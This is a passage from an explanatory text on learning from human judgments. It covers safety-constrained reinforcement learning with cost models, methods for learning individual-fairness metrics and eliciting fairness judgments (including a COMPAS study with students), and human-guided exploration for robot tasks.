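The weight $w$ can give more importance to the worst answers, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Adding a constant to every cost shifts both curves equally, so this constraint needs no zero point. But it only requires a policy to be safer than the reference, which may be very harmful. The formula also counts improvements but not deteriorations, so some answers can become more harmful if others improve enough. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

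In their tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 93 per cent of answers safe after Safe RLHF. It rated 97 per cent safe after a version of the new method that counted only the most harmful answers, and 92 per cent after one that weighted all answers equally. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini rated the first version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29 per cent of cases and more harmful in 25 per cent. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

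An average also depends on how large the costs are, which neither comparisons nor labels measure well. Suppose nine car journeys are safe, with a cost of −1 each, and a tenth ends in a crash. Costs of 5 and 50 for the crash fit its label and people's comparisons almost equally well. But the average is −0.4 with a cost of 5, which satisfies a limit of zero, and 4.1 with a cost of 50, which is far over the limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the ordinary Bradley-Terry cost model tends to underestimate such extreme costs. In their robot tasks, one collision often leads to more, so a few runs are much worse than the rest.

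Their remedy pushes the cost of unsafe behaviour above a margin instead of just above zero. In one task, where a robot had to reach targets without hitting obstacles, the cost limit was 20. A policy trained with the kind of cost model used in Safe RLHF had an average true cost of 27.0. One trained with the new method averaged 18.5 and was only slightly less successful at the task. Across six robot tasks, policies trained with the older cost model broke the limit in five, while those trained with the new method never did. The margin needs tuning because too large a value made the robots overcautious. The method also assumes that people's answers contain no errors.

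### Who ought to be treated alike

In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, the rule that a system should treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, the rule is

$$|p(u) - p(v)| \leq D(u, v)$$

where $p(u)$ is the chance that person $u$ gets a favourable decision, and $D(u, v)$, between 0 and 1, measures how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision. If two applicants are at distance 0.1, giving one an 80 per cent chance of a loan and the other 50 per cent is unfair. The rule is only as good as $D$, and each kind of decision needs its own. Two people who are equally good candidates for a loan may be very different candidates for a job as a firefighter.

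People therefore have to judge who *ought* to be treated alike for a particular purpose. DreamSim, by contrast, is based on judgments of which images look alike. A student who worked nights may deserve the same treatment as one with slightly higher grades and no job. If raters judged resemblance instead, the learned distance could depend on race, accent or whatever else stood out.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to estimate $D$ from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who understands the decision but may be unable to state a rule. The arbiter either judges whether person A is closer to B or to C (a triplet judgement) or gives the actual distance between two people. Distances are much harder to give consistently, so the method uses as few of them as possible.

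Ilvento's starting point is that underestimating a distance is safe. It makes the system treat two people more alike than necessary, which may cost accuracy but doesn't break the rule. The method picks one person, $r$, as a reference and estimates the distance between any two others as

$$D_r(u, v) = |D(r, u) - D(r, v)|$$

If $u$ is at distance 0.5 from the reference and $v$ is at 0.2, the two are at least 0.3 apart by the triangle inequality. Triplet judgements sort everyone by distance from the reference, and a few numerical answers then turn that ranking into approximate distances. For a thousand people and a tolerance of 0.05, this takes about 10,000 triplet judgements but only about 20 numerical answers, up to constant factors. The estimated distance between two people then never exceeds the true distance by more than 0.05.

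This estimate can be far too low, though. Two people who are both 0.4 from the reference get an estimated distance of zero, although they could be as much as 0.8 apart. Using several references and taking the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the arbiter. The main version assumes that all arbiters agree, never change their minds and give consistent answers. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. Both versions rely on the triangle inequality, which human similarity judgements sometimes break. Suppose an arbiter puts $u$ at 0.1 from $v$ and $v$ at 0.1 from the reference, but $u$ at 0.6 from the reference. The method then puts $u$ and $v$ 0.5 apart, five times the arbiter's figure, so it permits unequal treatment that the arbiter would call unfair.

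People may also find it hard to compare members of different groups. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) suggests ranking people within each group and treating those at the same relative position as similar, so that the top tenth of one group corresponds to the top tenth of another. This avoids the hard comparisons by assuming that people with equal rank in their groups deserve equal treatment. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) reported that there was little research on learning such measures of similarity.

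### Asking people about pairs of defendants

After an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, the tennis player James Blake wrote that he had said worse and not been penalised. He could identify unfair treatment by comparing two cases, without defining fairness or estimating a distance. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use this example to explain their method, which learns a decision rule directly from such comparisons. For each pair of people, A and B, a judge chooses one of four answers:

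- the system must treat A and B the same;
- A must do at least as well as B;
- B must do at least as well as A;
- the system may treat them differently.

The system uses data on past outcomes, not the judges, to learn what each of the two people deserves. It makes as few errors as it can while respecting the judges' answers. Judges may contradict one another, and their answers don't have to behave like distances.

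A rule that gave everyone the same chance would satisfy every answer exactly, but it could be very inaccurate, so the method has two allowances. Let $p_i$ be person $i$'s chance of a favourable decision, and $w_{ij}$ the share of judges who say that $j$ must do at least as well as $i$. Over $m$ pairs, the system has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \max\left(0,\; p_i - p_j - \gamma\right) \leq \eta$$

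The first allowance, $\gamma$, is the largest gap that does not count as a violation. The second, $\eta$, limits the average violation beyond that gap. If $i$ has an 80 per cent chance and $j$ has a 50 per cent chance, and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the gap exceeds $\gamma$ by 0.2. If half the judges object, the pair adds 0.1 to the sum. A view that few judges hold therefore has little influence, even if those few belong to the group the decision affects most.

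Training again uses multipliers, which raise the penalty on pairs whose constraints the system violates. Jung and colleagues prove that this gets close to the lowest error possible under the constraints if an ordinary learning algorithm can solve the underlying classification problem. With enough people and pairs, the average violation on new people is close to the average in training. Neither result guarantees fair treatment for any particular new pair.

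To test the method, they asked 43 undergraduates about defendants in Florida, using data from the debate over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the system should treat the two equally. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, but not whether the defendant had later been arrested again. They asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs.

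Respecting these answers raised the error rate much more for some students than for others. Without any constraints, the most accurate rule was wrong about 32 per cent of defendants. A small increase in errors removed most of the unfairness for some students, but for others the system could reduce unfairness only by moving towards random guessing, which is wrong half the time. The error rate tended to be higher for students who demanded equal treatment for more pairs (a correlation of 0.69), but it still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among those who chose about 16 pairs.

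This suggests that students had different ideas of fairness, but each saw different pairs, so some got harder sets by chance. A better test of disagreement would show everyone the same pairs. When Jung and colleagues pooled all the answers, they could reach the lowest possible error while violating the average constraint by about 25 per cent, so a minority of the demands caused most of the conflict with accuracy. COMPAS does not affect the students, and defendants, victims and judges might well answer differently. Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from the students' answers.

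### Letting people choose where to explore

The safety and fairness methods use people's answers to limit what a policy may do. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents Human-Guided Exploration, in which the answers affect only where a policy gains experience. A robot has to reach a goal, such as a kitchen with three particular doors open. A reward for reaching the goal is easy to write, but a robot that moves at random will almost never earn it. Rewarding novelty makes the robot try everything, including things unrelated to the goal.

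People see two states that the robot has already reached and say which is nearer the goal. A network, the *goal selector*, learns to estimate the distance $f(s, g)$ from state $s$ to goal $g$, using the Bradley-Terry model with the nearer state as the preferred one. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a state that the robot has reached before, favouring those with a small estimated distance to the goal.
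2. The policy tries to return to that state, and the robot then moves at random for a while, which may take it somewhere new.
3. The policy learns from the recorded path by *hindsight relabelling*. If the robot was heading for the microwave and ended up at the sink, the record becomes an example of how to reach the sink.
4. From time to time, people compare some of the newly reached states, and the goal selector learns from their answers.

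The chance of picking state $s$ in the first step is proportional to $e^{-\alpha f(s, g)}$. If three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3, then with $\alpha = 1$ the program picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 3$ it picks the nearest state 95 per cent of the time, and with $\alpha = 0$ people's answers have no effect on the choice.

Torne and colleagues first tested the method on six simulated tasks, with a program answering in place of people. The table shows the distance from the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own units. The learned reward comes from comparisons, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, and the hand-written reward is the one the program used to answer.

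| Task | Human-Guided Exploration | Learned reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck round walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three kitchen doors | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

The method did best on every task except the maze. At stacking and building, the hand-written reward, which contains no human mistakes, failed just as badly as the learned one. The method's advantage on those tasks must therefore come mostly from returning to promising states and learning from every path, not from tolerating wrong answers.

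For the kitchen task, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers. The researchers suggested that each volunteer give 30, which took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned faster than it had from the program's answers or from 1,670 answers by four people. The result shows that untrained people answering at different times are good enough, but not that a variety of judges helps, because the larger group also gave more answers. The volunteers knew the researchers, so they may have been more careful than paid strangers.

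A real robot arm also learned to move objects with about 130 answers and to draw the letter U with about 150. Both policies started from five human demonstrations. Drawing took about six hours of practice. Moving objects took 20 hours according to the main text and 30 according to the appendix.

### Why wrong answers do less harm

When comparisons train a reward model, a systematic mistake in them changes what the policy is trained to achieve. If people wrongly favour a dead end near the goal, the dead end earns a high reward and the policy may settle there. In Human-Guided Exploration, the same mistake sends the robot to the dead end to practise. The robot still learns correctly how to reach the dead end, because the recorded path leads there. This doesn't teach the policy to stop at the dead end when someone later asks for the goal.

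Torne and colleagues tested this in the four-room task by adding random errors to the distances behind the simulated answers. With large errors, the goal selector rated three places highly, only one of which was the goal. The robot divided its time among them and learned to reach all three. More errors slowed training, but the robot still succeeded. It also succeeded when people stopped answering partway through, because the program sometimes picks states that the goal selector rates poorly and the random movements continue.

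The protection is limited because the robot must reach the goal at least once to learn the way there. If people's mistakes are consistent and $\alpha$ is large, the program will rarely pick the states that lead to the goal, and a real robot may run out of time or break before it gets there. The method also needs a goal that the robot can recognise when it reaches it, such as an open microwave door. No final state defines a funny joke or a fair decision, so those criteria still depend on people's answers to determine what counts as success.
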